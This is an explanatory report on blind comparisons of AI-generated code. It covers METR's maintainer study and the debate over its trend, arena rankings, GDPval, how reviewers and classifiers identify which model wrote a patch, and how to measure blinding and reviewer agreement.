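Even if the assumption is right, 47 patches are too few to estimate the baseline precisely. The 68% is 32 acceptances out of 47, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars omit this uncertainty, as METR acknowledges, so they make the adjusted scores look more precise than they are.

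The main finding holds whether the baseline, the share of human patches that maintainers accepted, is 55% or 81%. The average gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance would be about 16 points at the lower baseline and about 30 at the higher one. The gap would close only if maintainers had accepted about 39% of the human patches, which is far below what the sample makes plausible.

The ranking of the models is also reliable as long as maintainers treated all the models' patches alike. It would be less reliable if one model's style was easier to recognise as AI. GPT-5's low acceptance rate could then reflect suspicion of AI as well as patch quality, and no adjustment based on human patches would reveal that.

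### Were the models getting any better?

METR also asked whether acceptance was rising as fast as test scores. It fitted straight lines to the five models' results by release date and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Without the adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points a year. Together, the two differences imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18.

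METR rightly regards this as weak evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster. Leaving out GPT-5 cut the overall difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so acceptance may have kept pace with test scores or risen faster.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, drew a much bolder conclusion from the same data. It argued that merge rates had not improved since early 2025, and that the models had therefore "not improved in their programming abilities for over a year". The blogger compared three descriptions of the merge rates: METR's gentle upward slope, a single step up in late 2024 with no change afterwards, and a flat line. He tested each one by fitting it to part of the data and measuring the average squared error of its predictions for the rest. The flat line had the lowest error,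 at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope.

The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points. The flat line beats the sloping one by less than 1.5 points, and there are only five models. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model from 2024. When it is left out, the line is fitted to four models released within months of one another and extended well back in time, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. A flat line avoids this problem, so it can score better even when the true trend is a moderate rise.

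GPT-5, one of the two latest models, did badly on code quality, so it pulls down the right-hand end of the chart. This may reflect the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models more than progress over time. If the scores are taken at face value, the flat line also fits better than the step, which would mean there was no improvement in late 2024 either, though the blogger thought there might have been.

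The argument continued on Hacker News, where the blogger commented as kqr. One commenter objected to METR's straight lines because acceptance can't go above 100%, and recommended a logistic curve, which levels off. The blogger replied that the two are nearly the same over such a narrow range, and that they did equally well in his test. He was right, but a curve with the same number of parameters has the same problem with five data points. Another commenter thought we could learn little from the study because the models had improved so much since September 2025.

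A week after METR's study appeared, the blogger behind Entropic Thoughts described himself in his newsletter, *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), as a pessimist about data who will call a slight upward trend no trend. That's a reasonable habit when someone is claiming progress on thin evidence. But his headline claim required showing that there was no trend, and failing to find one in five models doesn't show that.

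### What happened with later models

The blogger accepted that newer models might be better but complained that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully as METR had. That still seems to be true. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* page, which lists its shorter research reports, included no repeat of the maintainer study.

Other evidence leaves little doubt that the models have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast gains across METR's evaluations of public models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up, whereas those of early 2025 slowed them down. Becker and colleagues explain that the size of the speed-up is uncertain because many developers no longer want to take part in a study that makes them do some of their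 work without AI.

None of this shows what maintainers would think of a current model's patches. The closest evidence comes from automated evaluations. Lu and colleagues, who cite METR's experiments as a reason for building FrontierCode, had maintainers specify in advance what would make a patch mergeable. In their original results from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. These scores can't be compared with METR's because the tasks are different and no maintainer read the patches blind. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned requirements that maintainers had raised in real code reviews into tests. Many repairs that worked correctly still broke those requirements, so the kind of failure METR found hadn't disappeared by September 2026.

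A repeat of the study could also let the agents revise their patches after a refusal, as human contributors normally do. The agents had no chance to do so in this study, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks better prompting could have fixed many of the problems with quality and project conventions. It suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to finish a patch, including rounds of review. A model that can fix its patch after one short comment is more useful to a maintainer than one whose patch needs a rewrite, even if both patches are refused the first time.

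## What have other blind comparisons of model-written code found?

The maintainers in METR's study were experts reviewing fixes to their own projects, but the newest model whose code they reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other researchers and companies have collected far more verdicts, and some have included later models. But most used judges who weren't responsible for the code, or tasks that were smaller and more artificial than fixing a working program.

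### GitHub's trial of an AI assistant

In November 2024, GitHub published a randomised trial of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. The trial compared developers working with and without Copilot, not different models. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and asked each of them to write part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews. It received 202 valid submissions, 104 from the Copilot group and 98 from the other. Reviewers judged the code without knowing who had used Copilot.

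GitHub ran ten automated tests on each submission, and developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten. Then 25 developers whose own code had passed every test reviewed the anonymised submissions, marking errors line by line and deciding whether to approve each submission. They were 5% more likely to approve code written with Copilot, and they rated it 2.5% to 4.2% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision.

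These differences are small. By "code errors" GitHub meant faults such as unclear names, long lines and repeated code, not mistakes that stopped the program from working. Submissions written with Copilot averaged 4.63 errors in about 84 lines, compared with 5.35 in about 86 lines without it. GitHub presented this as 13.6% more lines of code per error. A reviewer would make about two fewer comments for every three submissions.

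Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* reported criticism of GitHub's study by Dan Cîmpianu, a developer in Romania. He thought the exercise was too simple and probably well covered by the assistant's training data. He also noticed that there were too few reviews. GitHub said that at least ten participants reviewed each of the 202 submissions, which would take at least 2,020 reviews, but it reported only 1,293, or about 6.4 per submission. Cîmpianu admitted that he was biased against AI hype, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic, and GitHub's article doesn't explain the shortfall.

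He also objected to having one group of participants review everyone else's work. Copilot users were more likely to pass every test, so they probably made up about 60% of the developers who qualified as reviewers. They had solved the same problem with the same assistant and may have preferred code that looked like their own, even with the label hidden. A comparison of models today could have the same problem if most of the reviewers use one of those models every day.

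### Votes from programmers in their editors

Later studies compared models directly, often through arenas, which collect blind pairwise comparisons from their users.

*Copilot Arena* collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users over three months in the editor Visual Studio Code. As a programmer typed, it showed two possible continuations of the code, one above the other in random order. Accepting one counted as a vote for it. Programmers were therefore choosing code they intended to use, in files they already knew.

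DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest of the ten models, closely followed by Codestral. The ranking was almost unrelated to the results of three fixed benchmarks, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Its correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, was 0.62. These correlations are rough because they are based on ten models at most, but they suggest that programmers' preferences depend on something the benchmarks don't measure.

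The votes in *Copilot Arena* may not measure what a maintainer means by quality. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is enough time to read two short completions but not to check how either would affect the rest of the program. Users could also ignore both suggestions and keep typing. This recorded no vote, so the ranking leaves out the occasions when neither model was useful. *Copilot Arena* served more than 4.5 million suggestions and received about one vote for every 390.

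The results also depended on prompting. General chat models write text from beginning to end, and early versions of the tool got unusable results when using them to fill a gap in the middle of a file. The researchers worked around this by letting a model repeat some of the surrounding code and then deleting the repetition. On a separate test of gap-filling, the new prompts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0%. Without these prompts, the model might have ranked much lower.

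### Votes after running the code

Reading the source is a poor way to judge some programs. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two attempts at a photo-gallery website. Both look reasonable as code, but anyone who opens the two pages can see that one is much better. The arena therefore ran both programs, let voters try them and edit the code, and revealed the models' names only after the vote.

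Over five months, the arena recorded more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 IP addresses. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models using 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran and the user made at least two requests. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini were clearly ahead of the other eight models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind. The full-size o1 finished in the middle group. The Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 came last.

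Running the code helps voters notice programs that don't work, but their votes are weak evidence of how easy the code is to maintain. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteer experts, and the other voters were members of the public whose skills nobody had checked. Voters mostly asked for new programs, such as websites, games and diagrams, and someone trying out a game has no reason to care whether another engineer could extend it next year. The ranking also counted a vote that both answers were bad as a tie, so two broken programs affected it in the same way as two excellent ones.

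Another arena, formerly called WebDev Arena, has users choose between websites built by two anonymous models, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. The arena measures whether a site looks and works as the user wanted, which also differs from whether a team should merge the code.

### Votes on the user's own project

Arena Mode is closer to ordinary engineering. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) introduced it in January as a feature of the company's code editor, Windsurf (now Devin Desktop). Two agents with hidden names work side by side on the user's project, with access to its files and tools. The user can send both agents the same follow-up requests or give each different ones. The user then picks a winner and continues from its work, so a careless choice can leave them building on the worse code.

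Conversations average three to six turns and can include questions about the code as well as changes to it, so users aren't always voting on a patch. Users can also choose which models to compare. If they pick two they know well, they only have to work out which is which, which makes the hidden names easier to guess.

Speed is a more serious problem for measuring code quality. *Copilot Arena* and *BigCodeArena* both hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready. Arena Mode shows each answer as it arrives and lets the user vote for the first one if it's good enough. In its *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, Cognition acknowledges that other arenas delay answers to keep the experiment fully blinded, but says it wants to reward speed as well as quality.

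The effect was visible in the first week's 40,000 votes. Gemini 3 Pro did better on its low reasoning setting than on high, and GPT-5.2 did better on low than on medium. Users probably didn't think the improvement from extra reasoning was worth the wait, which is also how Cognition interprets the results. It's unlikely that the extra reasoning made the code worse in both cases. Cognition's own fast model, SWE 1.5, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same week, which the company admitted looked awkward. The voting rules favour fast models like the one Cognition was selling, so SWE 1.5 could have won without any cheating.

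Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives the final results from 30 June, after which the company stopped maintaining the ranking. These were the top eight of 13 models:

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,098 | ±14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,081 | ±19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,058 | ±18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,031 | ±23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,028 | ±65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,022 | ±44 |
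| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,015 | ±30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,011 | ±18 |

On the usual scale for such scores, Claude Opus 4.6's 17-point lead over Opus 4.5 means it would win about 52% of votes between them. It would win only about 75% even against the last-ranked model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 911. Several positions are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 could belong anywhere from second to eighth, and there is no good evidence here that GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4.

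Anthropic's models took the first three places, which fits METR's finding that the company's models wrote better code than GPT-5. The support is weak because most of the models differ from those METR compared, and nobody can separate votes for better code from votes for a quicker answer.

### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's evaluation of professional work, collected tasks from 44 occupations, including software development. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied finished versions. Other people in the same occupation then compared unlabeled human and AI versions, and judged whether each AI version was better than the human one, as good or worse. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

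Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study. Graders rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human expert's. OpenAI ran the study and a competitor's model came first, so there is less reason to suspect favouritism than with Cognition's early results.

Models did comparatively well at software. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists software developers among the professionals whose work they matched or outpaced. But the software result comes from only five tasks, since the set that graders judged contains 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 45 software comparisons per model. If a model went from losing all nine comparisons on one task to winning them all, its software score would rise by 20 percentage points.

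The tasks also leave out much of what makes code review difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that required extensive unwritten knowledge, private software tools or communication with other people. A maintainer uses unwritten knowledge to spot a patch that doesn't use the project's usual helper function. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) also notes that models get only one attempt and can't revise their work after feedback. METR's study has the same limitation.

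Even after an hour, professionals often disagreed. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other chose a winner. Picking winners at random would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI also trained an AI grader to imitate the professionals, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. That figure is weak evidence about software, because the grader could run only Python and OpenAI had to exclude three of the five software tasks.

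OpenAI asked a second group of experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They most often judged it acceptable but not as good. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings and preferred it to the human version in 23%. Many of the losses were narrow, as with METR's rejected patches.

The masking was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change their style or content, and Grok's output sometimes included its own name.

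The overall ranking may also mislead anyone choosing a coding model, because many of the tasks called for slides, spreadsheets or formatted documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Claude's lead came partly from visual presentation, which matters little in a patch. Layout may not explain the whole gap between file types, though, because different occupations produce different kinds of file.

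Scores have since risen a long way. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave these rates of winning or tying against professionals:

- GPT-5.5: 84.9%
- GPT-5.4: 83.0%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 80.3%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67.3%

These rates are for all occupations together. On a set of 220 tasks, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 would be about four tasks, so it isn't a good reason to choose one over the other.

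Newer models are harder to compare with earlier ones. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from a variant called GDPval-AA v2, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. These scores can't be compared with the earlier percentages. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, don't include GDPval.

### What a single team can learn

A small team can run a blind trial on its own code, even though it can't recruit hundreds of professionals. Rob, the developer who had four models build an administration page for his blog, judged the four anonymised branches alone. He was better qualified than any of the arena voters in one respect, because he owned the site and would have to maintain whatever he merged.

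The trial revealed faults he could not have found in any public ranking, such as wrongly listed image folders and a missing screenshot. These faults matter to whoever will use the tool, and one example shows that they can happen.

He couldn't tell which model was better in general from one attempt each at one task, especially with the top two so close. A few more tasks wouldn't have been enough either. When a judge has to pick a winner between two equally good models on each of five tasks, one model will win at least four about 38% of the time. A team with so little data should use the trial to look for faults that would rule a model out, then choose among the rest on price or speed.

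A team can also learn from how the agents worked, which a blind reviewer of the finished patch doesn't see. Gradle gave its documentation bug to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and described the steps each one took. Fable 5.1 read the source code of Dokka, the documentation generator, and found that a later setting would overwrite the faulty one, which showed where a correction would take effect. It then built a small separate project to reproduce the bug. The team should judge the patches before opening the logs, because the logs will usually reveal which model is which.

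### What laboratories claim at launch

Companies often launch new models with praise from customers who tried them early. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model's code needed fewer rounds of changes to reach production quality and that developers found its messages easier to follow. Fabian Hedin, a co-founder of the app-building company Lovable, reported about 25% fewer steps with GPT-5.6 than with the previous model and 15% fewer stuck runs.

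Neither man said whether the testers knew which model they were using. This matters more for Crepezzi's statement than for Hedin's, because opinions of the model don't affect a software count of steps, but they can affect an engineer's judgement of whether code is ready for production. Engineers who get early access to a new flagship model will probably expect it to be better, and that expectation alone can raise their ratings, as it did in the study by Morabito and colleagues.

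OpenAI also chose which customers to quote, so a reader can't tell how many others saw no improvement. The praise may well be accurate, but it can't replace a blind comparison unless OpenAI also says what the testers knew and how often they preferred the older model.

### How the studies compare

Few blind comparisons combine expert judges, real tasks and current models. METR's study used expert judges and real tasks, but not current models. Arena Mode used real projects and more recent models, but nobody checked the voters' expertise, and speed influenced their choices. None of the studies below includes a model newer than GPT-5.5, so a team in December 2026 can't use them to determine which of the leading models writes code that its engineers would rather merge.

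| Study | Judges | What was hidden | Work judged | Size | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 25 developers who had done the same exercise | Whether the author had used Copilot | One small web-server exercise | 202 submissions, 1,293 reviews | Reviewers were 5% more likely to approve code written with Copilot |
| *Copilot Arena* | 1,642 users of a code editor | Model names | Short completions in users' own files | 11,604 votes on 10 models | DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came top |
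| Zhuo and colleagues | Members of the public and 15 volunteer experts | Model names, until after the vote | New programs that voters could run | 4,731 votes on 10 models | o3-mini and o1-mini came top |
| Cognition | Windsurf users | Model names, but not speed | Requests on users' own projects | 40,000 votes in the first week, 13 models in the final ranking | Claude Opus 4.6 came top, just ahead of Opus 4.5 |
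| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the same occupation | Whether a person or a model did the work, and which model | Self-contained tasks, five of them in software | 220 tasks, 7 models | Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons |
| METR | Four maintainers | Whether a person or a model wrote the patch, and which model | Fixes to the maintainers' own projects | 296 AI patches from 5 models, 47 human patches | Maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests |
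| Rob's trial | The owner of the site | Model names | One administration page | 4 branches, one per model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished narrowly ahead of Opus 4.6 |

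## Can reviewers tell who wrote the code?

Removing a model's name from its work is easier than removing its style. METR acknowledges that AI-written code "often makes certain mistakes or employs certain styles" that the maintainers reviewing it might have recognised. METR doesn't report asking them to guess who wrote each patch, so we don't know how often they would have been right.

### What gives an author away

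The easiest clues to remove are the signatures that agents add by design. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author, while Cursor and OpenAI's Codex add links to their own web pages. An agent may also leave a planning note or settings file that names the product.

Agents also have habits in how they describe their work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared pull requests from five agents and found that 97% of GitHub Copilot's began with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 231 characters, excluding the signature, compared with 35 for Codex's.

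The code can also be distinctive. Here are two correct fixes for the shop's export bug:

```python
def export_row(order):
    return [order.id, text_or_blank(order.customer.phone)]
```

```python
def export_row(order):
    # The phone number is optional, so convert a missing value
    # to an empty string before writing the row.
    customer_phone_number = text_or_blank(order.customer.phone)
    return [order.id, customer_phone_number]
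```

Both produce the same spreadsheet, but an engineer who uses one of the models every day might recognise the explanatory comment, the long variable name or the extra length. Error handling can be just as revealing if one model tends to wrap risky lines in a catch-all, as in the shop's original patch.

The main risk with reference patches is that reviewers will remember them. Even engineers who neither wrote nor approved the human fix may have since read the repaired function.

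### How often Google's reviewers guessed the author

The best measurement of how often reviewers can identify a hidden author comes from the Google experiment in which Murphy-Hill and colleagues hid authors' names. After approving a change, reviewers said how certain they were of the author's identity and, unless they were unsure, named someone. They named the right colleague in 77% of ordinary reviews (3,239 of 4,230), named the wrong one in 2%, and were unsure in the other 21%.

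Reviewers identified authors partly by programming style, but the most common clues were which part of the codebase had changed and what kind of change it was, such as another in a series of similar migrations. Authors also revealed themselves by messaging the reviewer, and some descriptions linked to design documents that identified them.

Most of these clues disappear when the authors are models. Every model in a comparison works on the same tickets, so the location of a change doesn't help a reviewer tell the models apart, and models don't message the reviewer to ask for a quick approval. A closer parallel is Google's "readability" review, in which a randomly assigned engineer checks that a change follows best practice for its programming language. These reviewers named the author correctly in 24 of 526 cases and were unsure in 500.

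Even that comparison is imperfect. The readability reviewers could have been reviewing code by almost any engineer at a huge company. But an engineer choosing among three models will be right a third of the time by luck, and may have read hundreds of patches by one of them. Google also didn't ask unsure reviewers for their best guess, so it would have missed any hunches that were better than chance.

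Hiding names did not visibly harm the reviews. For 92% of changes, reviewers thought it made no difference to quality. Engineers later undid changes approved during the trial about as often as changes the same reviewers had approved in the two weeks before and after it. Reviews took longer during the trial, but they also took longer in a control group that could see the names.

These results are reassuring for an evaluator who worries that masking makes reviewers careless. They are weaker evidence about truly blind review, because most of these reviewers knew who the author was anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues chose not to compare the reviews where the author could be guessed with the rest, because the two groups differed in too many other ways.

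### Can software identify the model?

Software can accurately identify coding agents from whole pull requests. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from the same five agents, and it reached an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that agent.

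In the later *AgenTag* study, Ghaleb tested which parts of a pull request make this possible. On a more balanced sample of the agents, a classifier that read only descriptions and commit messages scored 0.89, while one that read only the code scored 0.59. Adding the code to everything else didn't help. Deleting signatures, links and product names from the text lowered the score on the full set only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.947.

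Still, 0.59 is well above chance for five agents, and *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from code alone. The researchers had eight models write 32,000 C programs. Their classifier picked the right model out of five 95.4% of the time, and distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. Comments were the strongest clue. When both models wrote a program that prints a single message, GPT-4o added comments explaining its two lines, while GPT-4.1 added none.

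Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 0.59 and 95.4%. Bisztray and colleagues asked for complete programs, so the models chose everything from the layout to the names. A patch has to fit the surrounding code, which leaves less room for a recognisable style. The C programs also came from 300 templates, each used about 13 times per model, so many of the test programs may have closely resembled programs in the training data. For patches as small as those in METR's study, Ghaleb's lower figure seems the better guide.

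None of this shows that a person could do the same. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, while an engineer has only impressions from daily use. There seems to be no published test of whether engineers can name the model behind a patch. They may find it easier to recognise a company's models than a particular version. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written code, tests whether software can identify the company rather than the exact model, on the grounds that identifying individual models becomes impractical as their number grows.

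Impressions of a model's style can also be wrong. In his first paper, Ghaleb described Codex's commit messages as unusually detailed, because his classifier relied heavily on whether messages ran to several lines. In his second paper, he found that they were unusually short, and that the classifier had been identifying Codex by its lack of multi-line messages. An engineer could easily make the same kind of mistake about a model, and a confident wrong guess can influence a verdict as much as a right one.

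### How labels change judgement

Experiments that put different labels on the same work show how much a reviewer's beliefs about the author can matter. Huang, Leach and colleagues found in 2020, before today's coding agents existed, that engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written (*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*).

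The 9% competence penalty at the Chinese technology company also came from an experiment that held the code constant. According to Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But the experiment measured opinions of the engineer rather than of the code.

Butler and colleagues found no penalty at Microsoft, and their sample was large enough for the 95% confidence interval to exclude a competence penalty even half as large as the Chinese one. They suggest that their result may differ from the 2020 study's partly because the label in that study described a machine working alone. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI reviewers of research papers, which marked papers down for having an AI author but not for AI assistance.

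A label can also change how engineers read code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, which the researchers take to mean that the reviewers read no more thoroughly.

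Twelve of the 32 participants said they judged the labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI looked more for poor style, and those who distrusted it looked more for faulty logic. If engineers in a blind review recognise AI patches, their reasons for rejecting them may therefore reflect what they expected to find. The extra reading time is harder to interpret, because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, and some repeatedly compared it with the code, which they couldn't do for unlabelled passages.

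Larger effects appear where quality is more a matter of taste. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people judge literary passages by Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, with true authorship labels, false labels or none. The labels shifted preferences towards passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. Taste matters less in judging a bug fix, though it affects a verdict on code quality more than it affects a test result.

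None of these experiments tested whether reviewers judge the same patch differently when it carries a different model's name, which is the effect that matters most for a ranking. Evaluators would have to measure it to know whether it is a problem.

### Testing the mask

The usual test is to ask reviewers to guess the author after each verdict. With *k* equally common authors, random guesses are right one time in *k*, so a hit rate well above that means reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote the code.

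A blinding index also accounts for reviewers who say they are unsure. When there are two possible authors, the index is the number of right guesses minus wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "unsure". If reviewers make 100 judgements and get 60 right and 25 wrong, with 15 unsure, the index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. Guessing would produce a score of 0, and a score of 1 means that reviewers always identified the author correctly.

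The subtraction removes lucky guesses. If reviewers either recognise the author or guess at random between two authors, their guesses are right about as often as they are wrong, so 25 wrong guesses imply about 25 lucky ones. In the other 35 right answers, the reviewer would have recognised the author.

With more authors, each lucky guess comes with more wrong ones, and the formula becomes:

index = (right − wrong / (*k* − 1)) / all answers

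In the shop's trial, engineers do 180 reviews of patches by three models. If they guess right 80 times, guess wrong 70 times and are unsure 30 times, about 35 of the right guesses were lucky, and the index is (80 − 35) / 180 = 0.25. Google's index was about 0.77 in ordinary reviews and 0.05 in readability reviews. Google had so many possible authors that almost none of the right guesses were lucky.

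The shop should ask separately whether a person or an AI wrote the patch, and calculate that index separately for the human and AI patches. Its engineers do 180 reviews of AI patches and only 30 of human reference patches. Someone who always answers "AI" will be right 86% of the time and get an index of 0.71 on all the answers combined, even though they can't tell the difference. Calculated separately, the index is 1 for the AI patches and −1 for the human ones, which average to 0.

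If the shop asks reviewers who wrote each patch right after their verdict, they may start looking for clues in the next one. It could instead wait until the end and ask about a sample of patches, though by then the reviewers will have forgotten some of them. Either way, the shop shouldn't tell them whether they were right, because that would teach them to recognise the models.

The test can also miss cases where an engineer recognizes a model's style but can't name the model. Each engineer reads ten patches by each model, and may notice, for example, that one model writes a lot of comments. If that model's first few patches were bad, the engineer may be harsher on the rest. To check for this, the form can include a question about whether the patch seems to come from the same author as an earlier one.

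### Did the guesses affect the verdicts?

Correctly guessing which model wrote a patch biases the comparison only if it changes the reviewer's verdict. If reviewers recognise Model A in 30% of reviews, and recognising it makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept the patch, Model A's acceptance rate rises by three points (0.3 × 10). That could change which model leads when the rates are close, but it couldn't explain a 15-point lead.

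Two engineers review every patch in the shop's trial, so the shop can check whether guessing the model affects verdicts by comparing their verdicts on patches where only one of them guessed Model A. Simply comparing acceptance rates between patches guessed to be Model A's and the rest could mislead, because good patches might be easier to recognise.

Even a clear difference there wouldn't prove bias, because the verdict may have caused the guess. An engineer who likes a patch may credit it to the model with the best reputation. In the Microsoft experiment, Butler and colleagues asked reviewers for the author's job level, which was displayed on the screen, and only 48% of the answers matched it. The reviewers' ratings of the code correlated much more strongly with these answers (0.41) than with the displayed level (0.09). Reviewers seem to have answered with the level they thought the code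 deserved.

The shop can avoid this problem by using the true author instead of the guess. Before the trial, it asks each engineer which model they expect to do best. If engineers who favour Model A are no more generous than their colleagues to the patches Model A wrote, favouritism probably didn't affect the ranking much. If they are more generous, favouritism may still not be the cause, since they may favour the model because they like how it writes code.

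Only an experiment can show whether a model's name affects reviewers' decisions. After the main review, the team can label some spare patches with randomly chosen model names and have the engineers review them. Because the names are random, any consistent difference in acceptance comes from the name. The team has to mislead the engineers for an afternoon and explain this to them afterwards. Detecting a small effect also takes many reviews. If each of two names appears in 60 reviews and engineers accept about half the patches, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points.

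### What it costs to hide the style

Withholding descriptions and commit messages is easy and removes the material that reveals most about who wrote the code. But reviewers value clear descriptions because they save time. The shop could collect all its verdicts on the code first, then show the descriptions in a separate round and ask whether they change any verdicts. Showing each description straight after its patch would help engineers recognise who wrote the next patch.

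Uniform formatting takes no extra work if the project already runs an automatic formatter before every merge, but it won't do much to hide who wrote the code. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) found that putting all the code through the same formatter made it only slightly harder for software to tell ChatGPT's work from people's.

Stripping the comments hides more, but it has much bigger drawbacks. When Bisztray and colleagues removed comments, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 92.7% to 85.5% on a five-way choice where chance is 20%. But reviewers would lose part of what they are supposed to judge. Maintainers might disagree about whether the comment in the shop's second fix is helpful or clutter. If one model's comments explain its odd decisions and another's merely restate the code, deleting them removes a real difference between the models. Deleting comments can also break things,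 because some are instructions to other tools.

The best disguise would probably be to have another model rewrite every patch in a common style. Bisztray and colleagues cite a benchmark where this kind of paraphrasing cut a detector's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.65. But the engineers would then be reviewing the second model's code, and that model may have introduced or fixed bugs.

For most teams, it makes sense to run the project's usual formatter and change nothing else in the code. They can also withhold the names of the competing models from their engineers until all the verdicts are in, and recruit reviewers who normally use different models from one another. Some engineers will still recognise which model wrote a patch, but if they don't all favour the same model, their biases will partly cancel out.

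## How far do reviewers agree, and how many reviews does a ranking need?

Even if the masking works, two engineers can give the same patch opposite verdicts. The shop collects two reviews of every patch, so it can measure how often this happens. The less its reviewers agree, the more reviews it needs to tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two engineers review the same 100 patches. One accepts 60 and the other accepts 50. They both accept 40 and both reject 30, so their raw agreement is 70%.

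Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the code. If one engineer accepted 60% of patches at random and the other accepted 50%, they would both accept 30% (0.6 × 0.5) and both reject 20% (0.4 × 0.5), and so agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

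If reviewers agree 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two particular reviewers, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha work for larger groups. The shop needs one of the group measures because each of its 15 pairs of engineers has only seven patches in common.

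Raw agreement can make one set of judgements look more reliable than another when it isn't. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), two annotators agreed 89% of the time on one labelling task and 83% on another, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.66 and 0.67. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement on the first task and 48% on the second.

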